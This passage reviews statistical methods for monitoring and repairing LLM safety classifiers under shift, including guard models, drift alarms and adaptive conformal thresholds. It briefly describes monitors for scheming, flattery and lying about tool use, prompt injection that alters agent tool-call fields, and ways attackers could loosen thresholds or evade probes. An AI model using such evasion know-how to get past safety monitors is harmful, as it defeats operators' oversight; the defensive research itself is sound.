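The experiment also violated the method's assumptions, because all the calibration prompts were harmless and Leong labelled all the new ones harmful. Reweighting harmless prompts cannot show how a classifier scores harmful ones. Coverage can still rise, because a set that contains both "safe" and "unsafe" always includes the true label. Leong did not measure how often the sets contained both labels, so the repaired method may have raised coverage only by returning both labels for more prompts. Conformal methods that use feedback from earlier decisions avoid estimating these weights.

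### Adding a detector for unfamiliar text

The KS and CUSUM detectors usually need dozens of new prompts to detect a shift. An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector measures how unfamiliar a single conversation is, as the distance measure in AdaptiveGuard does. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tests whether such detectors can help a guard model with kinds of harm absent from its training data.

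Existing guard models were trained on most known kinds of harm, so Feng and colleagues trained their own on a restricted dataset. They then tested these guards on seven kinds of failure missing from that dataset. One was jailbreaks, and the others were failures in the model's own behavior, such as extreme flattery, scheming and lying about tool use.

They combined the two scores by simple addition:

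$$S = S_{\text{guard}} + \lambda\, S_{\text{OOD}}$$

They chose the largest $\lambda$ that did not reduce the share of familiar harmful conversations caught, and set the threshold to flag 1% of familiar harmless conversations. One detector used perplexity, which is high when a language model assigns a text low probability. The other applied the Mahalanobis distance, which AdaptiveGuard also uses, to the guard's activations. The table gives results for guards built on Google's Gemma 2 9B.

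| Monitor | Jailbreaks caught | Average over seven kinds of failure | Harmless Swahili conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard model alone | 46.3% | 38.8% | 0.0% |
| With perplexity | 61.1% | 43.1% | 10.9% |
| With Mahalanobis distance | 64.7% | 44.8% | 98.4% |
| With both | 70.0% | 45.7% | 97.8% |

The guard caught 90.8% of familiar harmful conversations, so unfamiliarity clearly lowered its catch rate. The detectors helped most with jailbreaks. On insecure code and the two kinds of deception about tools, every combination in the table caught less than 10%.

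Adding detectors can take less compute than using a larger guard. Among guards built on Qwen2.5, one with 1.5 billion parameters and both detectors caught 36.7% on average, compared with 36.0% for one with 32 billion parameters and no detector. But the benefit varied between guards, and adding both detectors to the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 raised the average only from 40.4% to 40.8%.

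The Swahili conversations were machine translations of harmless English ones. Although the threshold flagged only 1% of familiar harmless conversations, the Mahalanobis-distance monitor flagged nearly all the translations. A service that used this monitor could block almost everyone when it launched in a new country. Adding 20 harmless Swahili examples to the detector's training data reduced the false alarm rate on Swahili to 7.6% without lowering the average share of failures caught. Someone must first confirm that such examples are harmless, because mistakenly adding 20 attacks might make other attacks look familiar just as quickly.

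The guard model alone flagged none of the Swahili conversations, but this does not show that it can detect harm in Swahili. Feng and colleagues did not test harmful conversations in Swahili, and a guard that passed everything in the language would get the same result.

*Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) replaces the guard model with a system that learns only from safe text and flags whatever differs too much from it. On OffensEval, a collection of offensive posts, the system flagged 2.0% of safe texts at a threshold that caught 95% of harmful ones, compared with 75.2% for the best competing system.

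That comparison probably overstates the system's performance. Its safe test examples came from the same collections of instructions and chatbot conversations as its training data, while the harmful examples came from other datasets. Social media posts differ in style from chatbot instructions whether or not they are offensive, so the detector could score well by recognising the source. Ganguly and colleagues provide stronger evidence on OR-Bench, where they report 75% fewer wrong refusals than with traditional methods. Such a system would still have difficulty detecting an attack written in ordinary language, as AdaptiveGuard did.

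## A repair loop with a limited label budget

After an alarm based on scores, an operator still has to find out whether the classifier has become less accurate and, if so, correct it with as few labels as possible. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, 2026) describes a loop that does this within a fixed budget. The loop leaves the refusal classifier unchanged for as long as possible. Small probes estimate how likely each verdict is to be wrong, and the loop uses these estimates to correct verdicts and raise alarms. A "regime" is the set of items that received the same verdict, "safe" or "unsafe".

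### Agreement with a written policy

Sandoval and Topcu count a verdict as wrong if it conflicts with the operator's own written policy, which may differ from the one the classifier learned in training. They had a judge model, GPT-5-Nano, apply such a policy to about 28,000 pairs of prompts and answers from two public datasets. Its labels matched the human labels on 91.9% of pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF and 93.0% of pairs from WildGuardMix. After correction for chance, agreement was 0.84 and 0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement. Some of the disagreement may reflect different rules. For example, under the written policy, an answer is unsafe if it agrees to help with a harmful request, even when it contains nothing harmful.

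The probes read the classifier's activations at the point where it produces its verdict. All three classifiers in the study (Llama Guard 3, WildGuard and Beaver) are fine-tuned language models. Sandoval and Topcu argue that fine-tuning leaves many of the original model's features in place, so a probe trained on examples of the new policy can use features that have little effect on the verdict.

### A separate estimator for each verdict

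A wrong "safe" verdict misses harm, while a wrong "unsafe" verdict blocks something harmless, so the system has a separate probe and calibration map (a form of Platt scaling) for each verdict. To see how a single map can fail, suppose a shared probe gives 1,000 items the same score.

| Verdict | Items | Correct verdicts | Share correct | Estimate from one pooled map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 800 | 720 | 90% | 80% |
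| Unsafe | 200 | 80 | 40% | 80% |

The pooled map can only give all 1,000 items the overall share of correct verdicts, 80%. This is 10 points too low for the "safe" verdicts and 40 points too high for the "unsafe" ones. The rarer verdict always gets the larger error, because its error equals the other verdict's share of the items times the gap between the two verdicts' accuracy rates. With separate maps, the operator would see that most of the 200 blocks are wrong. Reversing them all would correct 120 verdicts and spoil 80.

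*Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions* (Gupta and Ramdas, 2021) reports the same problem in an image classifier. When the classifier's confidence was between 50% and 60%, its accuracy matched its confidence on average, but it was right only about 20% of the time when it predicted one class and about 90% when it predicted another.

Sandoval and Topcu's results support separate probes much more than separate maps. For Beaver on PKU-SafeRLHF, agreement with the judge was 86.7% with a shared probe and a shared map. Separate maps alone raised it to 88.9%, and separate probes alone to 92.0%. Across all six combinations of classifier and dataset, adding separate maps to separate probes changed average agreement by less than 0.03 percentage points.

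A likely reason is that the same feature can affect the two verdicts in opposite ways. A violent topic makes a "safe" verdict less likely to be correct and an "unsafe" verdict more likely to be correct. A shared probe uses the same feature weights for both verdicts, and a calibration map can only rescale its output. Separate probes avoid this problem, and each already learns probabilities for its own verdict during training, so separate maps have little left to correct.

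### Correcting verdicts

The system reverses a verdict when the estimated probability that the verdict is correct falls below 50%. This rule depends on the estimates being well calibrated, and before any drift their ECE was only 0.011 to 0.014. The table shows the effect of the corrections, averaged over ten random splits of the data.

| Classifier | Agreement with judge | Missed harm caught | False positive rate | Agreement with human labels |
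|---|---|---|---|---|
| **PKU-SafeRLHF** | | | | |
| Llama Guard 3 | 86.4% → 92.6% | 70% | 4.9% → 8.0% | 89.2% → 92.2% |
| WildGuard | 90.6% → 93.2% | 38% | 12.0% → 6.7% | 91.7% → 92.3% |
| Beaver | 78.7% → 92.0% | 81% | 1.8% → 8.8% | 81.3% → 91.6% |
| **WildGuardMix** | | | | |
| Llama Guard 3 | 92.3% → 94.3% | 35% | 4.1% → 2.6% | 95.0% → 94.6% |
| WildGuard | 93.2% → 94.5% | 29% | 3.8% → 2.6% | 98.7% → 95.7% |
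| Beaver | 89.8% → 93.3% | 55% | 0.5% → 2.8% | 90.3% → 93.8% |

The corrections caught between 29% and 81% of the harmful items that the classifiers had passed. These percentages don't account for harmful items that the classifiers had blocked but the corrections let through. The highest percentage, for Beaver, also came with nearly five times as many false positives.

Changing Beaver's threshold would have produced much of the same gain. Sandoval and Topcu also trained probes that read only the classifier's score, which amounts to little more than moving the threshold. On PKU-SafeRLHF, these probes raised Beaver's agreement with the judge to 88.6%. But for Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, they raised agreement by at most 1.2 points and caught only 3% to 22% of the missed harm. Those two guards had passed many harmful items with confident "safe" scores, and recalibration cannot separate such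 items from harmless ones. The activations contain the information needed to separate them, but an operator who uses a classifier through an API usually cannot read the activations.

The last column of the table shows a drawback of relying on a judge. On WildGuardMix, the corrections moved two of the three guards away from the human labels, and WildGuard's disagreement with those labels rose from 1.3% to 4.3%. Most of that dataset's items came from WildGuard's own training set, so the 1.3% understates its disagreement on new data. Still, the probes learned the judge's decisions, including any mistakes. An operator would want this change only if the judge's decisions follow the policy better than the annotators' labels do.

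### Estimating error rates without labels

If $e_i$ is the estimated probability that verdict $i$ is wrong, adding up these probabilities gives the expected number of missed harmful items ($\widehat{FN}$) and false alarms ($\widehat{FP}$):

$$\widehat{FN} = \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{safe}} e_i, \qquad \widehat{FP} = \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{unsafe}} e_i$$

*Performance Estimation in Binary Classification Using Calibrated Confidence* (Kivimäki, Białek and colleagues, 2025) uses sums of this kind to estimate precision and recall. Suppose 9,000 "safe" verdicts have an average error probability of 3%, and 1,000 "unsafe" verdicts have one of 20%. The expected totals are 270 misses and 200 false alarms, or 4.7% of all verdicts. Adding the 270 misses to the 800 "unsafe" verdicts expected to be correct gives an estimated 1,070 harmful items and a false negative rate of 25%. If a correction reverses a verdict,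 its error probability becomes $1 - e_i$.

Such an estimate saves a lot of labelling when harm is rare, but it is accurate only if $e_i$ is well calibrated on current traffic. Suppose a new jailbreak adds 500 harmful items that receive "safe" verdicts and are assigned the same 3% error probability as ordinary items. The estimated number of misses rises by 15, from 270 to 285, while the true number rises by 500, from 270 to 770.

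Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues (2025) proved in *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring* that average confidence is an unbiased estimate of accuracy if the confidence is calibrated. In their simulations with recalibrated scores, the error of the estimate had a correlation of 0.98 to 0.99 with the calibration error. Calibrating each class separately can also improve the estimate. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) combined per-class calibration with several confidence measures in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* and report 43% lower estimation error than earlier methods on real-world image classification.

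No such method can work for every kind of shift. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that accuracy on new data cannot be identified without assumptions about how the data changed, because the same inputs are compatible with different labels. For example, *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) notes that a model may remain confident in predictions that a policy change has made wrong.

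### Raising the alarm

For each verdict, Sandoval and Topcu's monitor counts the items whose estimated probability of being correct is below 50% and those below 95%, rather than using the average directly. It accumulates evidence much as a CUSUM detector does, and raises an alarm when either count stays above its normal rate for long enough.

To simulate drift, Sandoval and Topcu ran Llama Guard 3 on WildGuardMix and withheld ten categories of harm, such as fraud and disinformation, from the probes' training. Each test stream began with 2,000 ordinary items. Over the next 19,000, the share of items from one withheld category rose steadily from zero to 30%. The monitor detected all ten categories in all 100 runs, and the median share at detection was 11.5%. By that point, about 7,300 items had arrived since the rise began, roughly 420 of them from the withheld category.

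The topics came from the dataset's own list and were added on a fixed schedule, and nobody adapted the prompts to evade the probes. If an attacker found prompts that both the classifier and the probes treated as ordinary, the counts would not change.

The monitor also raised false alarms in 14 of 90 streams without drift. At that rate, a service with a million items a day would get about eight false alarms daily, and each would use at least 600 labels under the loop's rules. A KS detector on the classifier's scores also found every category, at a median share of 13.4%, with no false alarms in the same 90 streams. Both monitors were allowed a false-alarm rate of 30% per stream, but the KS detector stayed much further below that limit. The monitor's earlier alarms may therefore come from a threshold that is looser in practice rather than from a better signal.

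### From alarm to repair

The loop then has six steps:

1. The monitor raises an alarm, and the operator records the current mix of traffic.
2. The operator labels 300 new items drawn from that mix. This is the audit.
3. The operator retrains the probes with some of these labels and refits the calibration maps with the rest.
4. The operator tests the new probes on another 300 labelled items, which play no part in training. The repair passes if recall is no more than five percentage points below its level before the drift and the false positive rate no more than five points above.
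5. If the repair fails, the operator adds 300 labels to the audit and tries again, up to 1,200.
6. If the fourth attempt fails, the operator fine-tunes the classifier itself and fits new probes to it.

An episode can therefore use up to 1,500 labels before fine-tuning. After a successful repair, the new category becomes part of the reference traffic, and the operator recalibrates the monitor.

Xin and colleagues respond to an alarm by updating the classifier's weights directly. Their DriftGuard system trains on likely misses, likely false positives and uncertain cases. On one test set, this raised the share of toxic comments caught from 71% to 85%. These hard examples are useful for training, but their mix differs from that of real traffic, so an operator would still need a representative sample to calibrate the scores, which the audit in step 2 provides.

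### What counted as a repair

Sandoval and Topcu ran the loop on 100 simulated episodes, ten for each category. Of these, 79 ended in a successful repair within the label budget, 64 of them after the first audit. The median episode used 600 labels.

"Successful" means only that the new probes passed the check. They had higher recall than the old probes on the same items in 44 of the 79 episodes, equal recall in 27 and lower recall in 8. The median change was 1.4 percentage points. Many of the old probes would probably have passed too, since their median recall in these episodes was 79.2% and the only published requirement, from one episode, was 76.1%.

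The check is also very noisy. In that episode, only 47 of the 300 test items were harmful, so each one counted for 2.1 points of recall. A system whose true recall was still 81%, its level before the drift, would fail such a check about one time in six, and one whose recall had dropped to 71% would pass about one time in four. The judge's labels add to the uncertainty. If the judge disagreed with human annotators as often as it did on WildGuardMix overall, about 21 of the 300 labels would differ from theirs.

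When only the supply of data limited the audits, 87 of the 100 episodes ended in a repair, up from 79 under the label budget. Of the 21 episodes that had failed under the budget, 11 now passed. Part of this increase was luck, since five of the 11 used no more labels than the budget allowed and passed because the audit drew different items. Three episodes that had passed under the budget now failed. The 13 that failed this time had used between 1,817 and 3,720 labels, so more labels alone rarely solved the problem.

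Sandoval and Topcu carried out the final step, fine-tuning, on only one episode. It raised Llama Guard 3's recall from 76.3% to 82.5%, but also raised its false positive rate from 4.7% to 7.5%. New probes then lowered the false positive rate to 3.1% and recall to 79.1%. On a larger test set of 2,820 items, the old classifier also met the requirement, both with updated probes and with no probes, so the fine-tuning that had seemed necessary on the small check was not needed.

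### Several campaigns in a row

Five further tests introduced new categories one after another into the same system and produced twelve accepted repairs in total. Three tests ended when a repair failed, and the other two ended when a new category set off no alarm. By then, the reference traffic already contained several earlier categories, so the new one did not raise the counts enough to stand out. In the longest test, more than half of the reference traffic was attack material.

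The operator audits only after an alarm, so if the monitor misses a category, the operator gets no labels that could show whether it did any damage. The operator could reduce this risk by labelling a small random sample at regular intervals, even without an alarm.

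## Adjusting the threshold after every prompt

Adaptive conformal inference moves the threshold slightly after every prompt whose outcome is known, whereas the repair loop changes nothing until an alarm goes off. Gibbs and Candès (2021) introduced the method in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*.

To control false positives, the operator stores the scores of a set of harmless prompts and picks a target rate $\alpha$. A split conformal threshold would flag roughly the top share $\alpha$ of those scores for good. The adaptive rule flags the top share $\alpha_t$, a working level that changes after each harmless prompt:

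$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma\,(\alpha - e_t)$$

Here $e_t$ is 1 if the system flagged harmless prompt $t$ and 0 if it passed, and $\gamma$ is the step size. A false alarm makes the system less likely to flag later prompts, and each correct pass makes it slightly more likely to. The same rule can control misses if the operator uses harmful prompts instead, in which case each miss makes the system more likely to flag.

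The table follows the rule with a target of 10% and a step size of 0.01.

| Harmless prompt | Working level | Outcome | Change in level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | Passed | +0.001 |
| 2 | 0.101 | Passed | +0.001 |
| 3 | 0.102 | Flagged | −0.009 |
| 4 | 0.093 | Passed | +0.001 |
| 5 | 0.094 | | |

With 1,000 stored scores, the threshold is just below the 102nd highest score for the third prompt and just below the 93rd highest for the fourth. One false alarm offsets nine correct passes, so the level can stay steady only if one in ten harmless prompts sets off a false alarm.

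A larger step adapts faster but makes the level swing more. Gibbs and Candès show that the best step grows with the square root of the speed at which the ideal level moves, but an operator doesn't know that speed. They used a step of 0.005 to forecast the volatility of stock prices, with a coverage target of 90%. With a fixed level, coverage strayed far from 90% for some stocks, such as Fannie Mae in the 2008 crisis. With the adaptive rule, coverage over two-year windows varied no more than would be expected by chance.

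### Why the average error approaches the target

Adding up the updates from the first harmless prompt to the last, number $T$, gives

$$\alpha_{T+1} = \alpha_1 + \gamma \sum_{t=1}^{T}(\alpha - e_t) \quad\Rightarrow\quad \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} e_t - \alpha = \frac{\alpha_1 - \alpha_{T+1}}{\gamma T}$$

The left side of the second equation is the gap between the actual false positive rate and the target. This gap must shrink as $T$ grows if the level stays bounded.

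The level cannot run away because it corrects itself at both ends. Below 0, the rule sets the threshold above every possible score, so the system flags nothing, makes no false alarms and the level rises. Above 1, the system flags everything, so every harmless prompt is an error and the level falls. A single step is always smaller than $\gamma$, which keeps the level between $-\gamma$ and $1+\gamma$. Therefore

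$$\left|\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} e_t - \alpha\right| \;\leq\; \frac{\max(\alpha_1,\, 1-\alpha_1) + \gamma}{\gamma T}$$

This argument requires no assumptions about the prompts, so it holds during any shift, and even against attackers who see every decision and use it to choose their next prompt. Like the split conformal guarantee, it holds for any classifier and does not limit how much harm gets through.

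### A false positive target of 0.1%

With $\alpha$ = 0.001 and a step size of 0.01, the bound is 100.9 divided by $T$. It falls to 0.01%, a tenth of the target, only after about a million labelled harmless prompts.

In practice the average usually settles much sooner. If the level stays within 0.01 of where it started, the gap is at most $1/T$, which is 0.01% after 10,000 prompts. But the rule achieves this by turning off blocking after a false alarm, which is worrying. One false alarm lowers the level from 0.001 to −0.00899, and each correct pass raises it by only 0.00001. The level therefore stays below zero for about the next 900 harmless prompts, and during that time the system lets every prompt through, including harmful ones.

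This would keep happening even if traffic never changed. Suppose the stored prompts match the traffic perfectly, so that a working level of 0.2% gives a false positive rate of 0.2%. Starting from zero, the level would climb for about 400 harmless prompts on average before the next false alarm, then stay below zero for about 600 more. The system would meet its target but be switched off 60% of the time.

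Under the same conditions, a step size of 0.0001 would almost never push the level below zero, but the worst-case bound would take about 100 million harmless prompts to fall to a tenth of the target. Step sizes that work well for the 10% target used in most published tests are therefore poor guides for a refusal classifier.

Labelling for a false-alarm target takes less work than one might expect from these numbers. A prompt that passed cannot be a false alarm, so reviewers need to label only the flagged prompts. The operator can count the rest as harmless, which introduces little error when harmful prompts are rare. Labelling for a miss-rate target is much harder, because the misses are among the prompts that passed, which hardly anyone reviews.

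### When most labels are missing

*Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (Skalse, Pona and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for this situation. For each prompt, the system either outputs a set of possible labels or asks for the correct label, but never both, so its outputs are never checked against the correct label. A cascade can work like this if a person or a larger model handles some prompts and nobody checks the rest.

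The method starts with a list of candidate thresholds $m$ between 0 and 1. For a given $m$, the set contains every label whose probability is within $m$ of the most likely label's. At $m = 0$ the set normally holds one label, and at $m = 1$ it holds all of them. The system then repeats these steps:

1. With a small fixed probability $\epsilon$, it asks for the correct label. It can then work out how every candidate would have done on that prompt. A candidate earns nothing if its set would have missed the label, and otherwise earns $1 - m(1-\beta)$, so tighter thresholds earn more. The operator chooses $\beta$ to set how much coverage matters compared with small sets.
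2. It divides each candidate's loss on that prompt by $\epsilon$, the same weighting that removes the bias from selective review.
3. On the remaining prompts, it picks a candidate at random, strongly favouring those with the highest estimated totals, and outputs that candidate's set.

Over $T$ prompts with $|M|$ candidates and $\epsilon = T^{-1/3}$, Skalse and colleagues prove that

$$\text{expected coverage} \;\geq\; \beta - \frac{2\sqrt{\ln |M|} + 1}{T^{1/3}}$$

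Coverage here counts every request for a label as a miss, so the coverage of the sets alone is somewhat higher.

A test of the method on WildGuardMix used a small language model to sort prompts into a safe class and 13 kinds of risk. The model was trained only on ordinary prompts. Its accuracy was 0.785 on ordinary prompts and 0.591 on 6,404 adversarial rewrites. On the rewrites, with $\beta$ = 0.75, the method's coverage was 0.776 with eight candidate thresholds and 0.721 with 64. The average set had 5.75 labels with eight thresholds and 2.99 with 64.

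These results are far better than the guarantee. With 32 candidates and 6,404 prompts, the subtracted term is about 0.25, so the guaranteed coverage is only 0.50 when $\beta$ is 0.75. Reducing the term to 0.01 would require about 105 million prompts and 220,000 labels.

Skalse and colleagues also ran the adaptive rule on the same prompts. It received the correct label after every prediction, while their method received about 5% of the labels. The adaptive rule produced smaller prediction sets at similar coverage, but they describe the gap as surprisingly small. This is encouraging for operators who can obtain few labels.

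The experiment measures coverage among 14 classes, which doesn't give an operator the miss rate, because a set with three labels, one of them "safe", doesn't settle whether to block a prompt. The proof also assumes that nobody picks prompts in response to the system's decisions. Skalse and colleagues allow for an attacker who knows the classifier and the method in full, but the attacker has to write the whole sequence of prompts in advance.

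### Why coverage cannot rank online methods

*Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026) notes that returning every label each time trivially meets a coverage target. *PromptShift-CRC* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) adds weighted conformal prediction to the adaptive rule, giving more weight to past prompts whose embeddings resemble the current one. If the current prompt is unlike all of them, the method relies mostly on the most recent prompts.

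Opoku and Banahene prove that the long-run bound is the same for any choice of weights. The summation above depends on how the system turns a level into a threshold only at the two extremes. Long-run coverage ends up near the target whether the weights are good, bad or random, so it can't show which weights are better.

They therefore compared error rates in the first 150 prompts after a shift. The table gives averages over five kinds of artificial stream, with 30 runs of each and a 10% error target. DtACI is a later version of the adaptive rule that uses several step sizes at once and adjusts their weights as it runs.

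| Method | Long-run coverage | Error rate after a shift |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | 33.4% | 80.2% |
| Recent prompts only, no feedback | 85.4% | 31.1% |
| Adaptive rule with a short window | 90.1% | 8.8% |
| PromptShift-CRC | 90.1% | 9.0% |
| PromptShift-CRC without feedback | 87.9% | 21.4% |
| DtACI | 90.9% | 7.9% |

Removing feedback from PromptShift-CRC more than doubled the error rate after a shift, while replacing the similarity weights with a plain window of recent prompts made almost no difference.

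Opoku and Banahene also ran the adaptive rule with five window lengths and compared methods at the same average threshold, so that a more generous threshold would not look like an improvement. In this comparison, PromptShift-CRC was within 0.55 percentage points of the adaptive rule on every artificial stream and within 0.2 points on all eight tests with real model outputs. In one of these tests, GPT-2 continued 4,000 prompts that shifted between more and less toxic groups. The error rate after a shift was 9.5% for PromptShift-CRC, 10.0% for the adaptive rule with a short window, and 9.3% for the adaptive rule with the longest window.

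The similarity weights barely distinguished similar prompts from others in that test. When a prompt came from the most toxic group, the method gave other prompts from that group only 1.03 times the weight of prompts from elsewhere. Sharper weights did single out similar prompts but brought no consistent gain, because prompts on the same topic can carry very different risks. The method's one practical advantage is avoiding a bad choice of window. The best window was the shortest for the artificial streams and the longest for the toxicity test, and PromptShift-CRC beat the worst window in every case.

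The method also measures how much each prompt differs from earlier ones. On real outputs, this measure did not work as an alarm because it predicted errors no better than chance (AUC between 0.43 and 0.51). In the toxicity tests, the most unusual prompts had fewer errors than the rest.

### A held target can hide a shift

The feedback that keeps the error rate on target also removes the most obvious sign of trouble. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (Dubey and Huo, 2026) gives an example from a question-answering system that looks up documents before it answers. A small Qwen2.5 model scored ten possible answers to each question, and the system returned every answer that passed a threshold. After 500 questions, the questions switched to a single subject. The table compares an online conformal threshold with a fixed one on the same scores. The target is for 10% of the returned sets to omit the correct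 answer.

| Questions after the switch | Online: sets that miss | Online: answers per set | Fixed: sets that miss | Fixed: answers per set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change of subject | 10.1% | 8.84 | 12.6% | 8.63 |
| Computer science | 10.2% | 8.54 | 23.6% | 7.71 |
| Philosophy | 10.7% | 8.89 | 48.6% | 5.65 |

With the fixed threshold, the miss rate nearly quadrupled on the philosophy questions. The online method kept its miss rate on target by loosening the threshold until it again returned almost nine answers out of ten, while the fixed threshold would have allowed fewer than six. An operator could have seen the change by logging the online method's threshold, but not by watching its miss rate or the size of its answer sets, which were almost as large before the switch.

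A shift can go unnoticed because adjusting a refusal classifier's single threshold can hold only one of its two error rates on target. Suppose a new jailbreak scores like ordinary harmless prompts. If the operator controls the miss rate, the rule lowers the threshold until the classifier catches enough of the attacks, and the classifier then refuses more harmless prompts. If the operator controls the false positive rate, that rate stays on target while the attacks get through. The error rate to monitor is therefore the one that the rule does not control.

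Dubey and Huo's own remedy is a separate alarm on the fixed threshold. It works like a gambler who starts with one unit and bets on each question that the system will miss. If $M_t$ is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, and $b$ is the highest acceptable miss rate, the wealth changes by

$$E_t = E_{t-1}\,\bigl(1 + \lambda\,(M_t - b)\bigr)$$

With $b$ = 10% and a stake $\lambda$ of 1, a miss multiplies the wealth by 1.9 and a correct set multiplies it by 0.9. At a true miss rate of 10%, the expected wealth stays at one unit, so the chance that the wealth ever reaches 40 is at most 1 in 40. At a miss rate of 48.6%, the wealth would typically reach 40 within about 15 questions.

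The actual alarm adjusts its stake as it runs. It went off within 5,000 questions in all 210 runs with a harmful shift and in none of the 222 runs with a benign shift or no shift. It needs the correct answer to every question it bets on, so it does not solve the shortage of labels. But an operator who already collects labels for an online threshold can reuse them to check what a frozen copy of the old threshold would have done.

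### Frozen and recalibrated thresholds for tool calls

Constantly adjusting the threshold is not always worthwhile. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) compared frozen and recalibrated thresholds for AI agents. These agents act by filling in the fields of structured commands, such as a payment or an email, and hidden text in a document can trick them into changing the recipient. A detector scores each field by how much it seems to come from untrusted text, and fields with low enough scores are let through. The paper set separate thresholds for fields with different roles, such as recipients, passwords and message text. It allowed at most 2% of recipient-type fields to be both altered by an attacker and let through.

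In one test, they made the detector noisier in nine stages. "Recalibrated" here means they chose new thresholds at each stage, not after every prompt.

| Thresholds | Altered recipient-type fields let through |
|---|---|
| One for all roles, frozen | 1.7%, rising to 5.7% |
| One per role, frozen | 0.5–1.0% |
| One per role, recalibrated at each stage | 0.1–0.5% |

Most of the improvement came from giving each role its own threshold. In another test, Rahman and colleagues applied the thresholds to eight new combinations of models and attacks. Frozen thresholds for each role met the 2% limit in every case. After recalibration on the new data, 97.5% of cases met it. Recalibration is meant to hit the limit itself, so it can remove a margin that a cautious frozen threshold happens to have.

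Recalibration looked much more valuable when attackers avoided copying their text word for word. A single frozen threshold then let through 4.8% of the fields on average and 60% in the worst case, while recalibrated thresholds for each role let through 0.04%. Because the second setup added both recalibration and separate thresholds, the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

On these attacks, one version of the detector ranked fields worse than chance, with an AUC of 0.39, and the system met its limit by blocking or changing 84% of harmless fields. With a detector whose AUC was 0.74, the system still blocked or changed 77% of them. When a detector ranks fields this poorly, a method that only has to meet an error target will meet it by blocking nearly everything.

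### Labels that arrive late

The basic rule assumes that the outcome of each prompt is known before the next one arrives, but reviewers may need hours or days. Wang and Simeone (2026) analyse the delay in *Capacity-Constrained Delayed Feedback for Online Conformal Risk Control*. Online conformal risk control extends the adaptive rule from yes-or-no errors to any loss $L$ between 0 and 1, so that missing a mildly harmful prompt can count for less than missing a dangerous one. The version they study also moves the threshold $r$ directly. Each time a label arrives, the threshold changes by $\eta\,(L - \alpha)$, where $\eta$ is the step size. If scores run from 0 to 1 and no label takes longer than $d$ prompts to arrive, the gap between average loss and target after $T$ prompts is at most

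$$\frac{1}{\eta T} + \frac{d+1}{T}$$

At a step size of 0.01, a delay of 100 prompts roughly doubles the bound. A delay of a million prompts, which might be one day on a large service, makes it about 10,000 times as large. At that rate, the bound would take 10 billion prompts, or about 27 years, to fall to a tenth of a 0.1% target.

Late labels can also make the threshold swing too far. Suppose a service gets a million harmless prompts a day, its threshold flags 0.3% of them, and the labels arrive in one batch each night. With a 0.1% target and a step size of 0.01, the first night's 3,000 false alarms raise the threshold by 0.01 × (3,000 − 1,000) = 20. No score exceeds 1, so the system blocks nothing for the next two days. The threshold falls by 10 on each of those nights, which returns it to where it began, and the cycle repeats. The false positive rate averages exactly 0.1%, but the system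 blocks nothing two days out of three. The step size has to suit the number of labels that arrive together.

Where the operator applies a late correction also matters. El Halabi and Brandt (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback*, study a rule that adds the correction to the level in force when the system made the decision. With a delay of five steps, the first decision affects the sixth and the eleventh but none in between. The rule therefore splits into five separate copies, each with a fifth of the updates. By the summation argument, a delay of 100 makes this rule's bound 100 times as large. Correcting the current threshold would only double the bound, so that is the better choice under these worst-case bounds.

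El Halabi and Brandt also argue that a delay's length matters only relative to how long past data stays informative. Their time series simulations support this more for some kinds of change than for others. For a refusal classifier, labels that arrive after two days can still help against a jailbreak that circulates for months. If an attack lasts one afternoon, those labels move the threshold after the attack has ended, when the change only harms ordinary traffic.

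Review teams can also keep only a limited number of cases open at once. Wang and Simeone's method picks at random which cases to follow and gives the labels it receives more weight to make up for the cases it doesn't follow. If the team can follow $K$ cases at once, the bound shrinks in proportion to $(d/T)^{K/(K+1)}$, compared with $d/T$ when it follows all of them. The exponent is 1/2 with one open case and 0.9 with nine, so with a fairly small queue the bound shrinks almost as fast as it would if the team followed every case.

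### Feedback that attackers can influence

If the threshold is adjusted after every reported outcome, false reports can move it too. In *Online Conformal Prediction with Corrupted Feedback*, Wang, Zecchin and Simeone (2026) consider reports that are sometimes wrong because of noise or manipulation. Part of their bound on the resulting error depends on the difference between how often correct decisions are reported as errors and how often errors are reported as correct. If both happen equally often, they cancel in that part of the bound.

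When errors are rare, randomly flipping reports creates more false reports of error than false all-clears. With a 10% error target, nine decisions in ten are correct, so flipping 5% of all reports at random creates false reports of error for 4.5% of decisions and false all-clears for 0.5%. In an image-classification test, such flips made the prediction sets larger than necessary. With a 0.1% target, nearly every random flip is a false report of error.

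For a false positive target, a false report of error is a rightly blocked prompt that someone recorded as harmless. Suppose the target allows a service to wrongly block 1,000 harmless prompts a day, and reviewers mistakenly label 500 blocked harmful prompts as harmless. The rule counts those 500 as false alarms and raises the threshold until real false alarms fall to about 500, which lets more harmful prompts through. An operator who takes labels from user complaints or appeals is especially vulnerable to these mistakes, because each accepted false alarm raises the threshold as far as 999 correct passes lower it.

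Attackers may not need false labels. They could send harmless prompts that look dangerous, which the system would flag and reviewers would correctly mark as harmless. The rule would then loosen the threshold for everyone. The long-run guarantee would still hold, since it applies only to an average over whatever harmless prompts arrive.

Wang and colleagues propose a filter that catches some incorrect reports. When the threshold is above every possible score, the system blocks nothing, so any report of a false alarm must be wrong and the rule can ignore it. This stops the threshold from drifting further out of range, but the filter cannot identify incorrect reports while the threshold is within the normal range.

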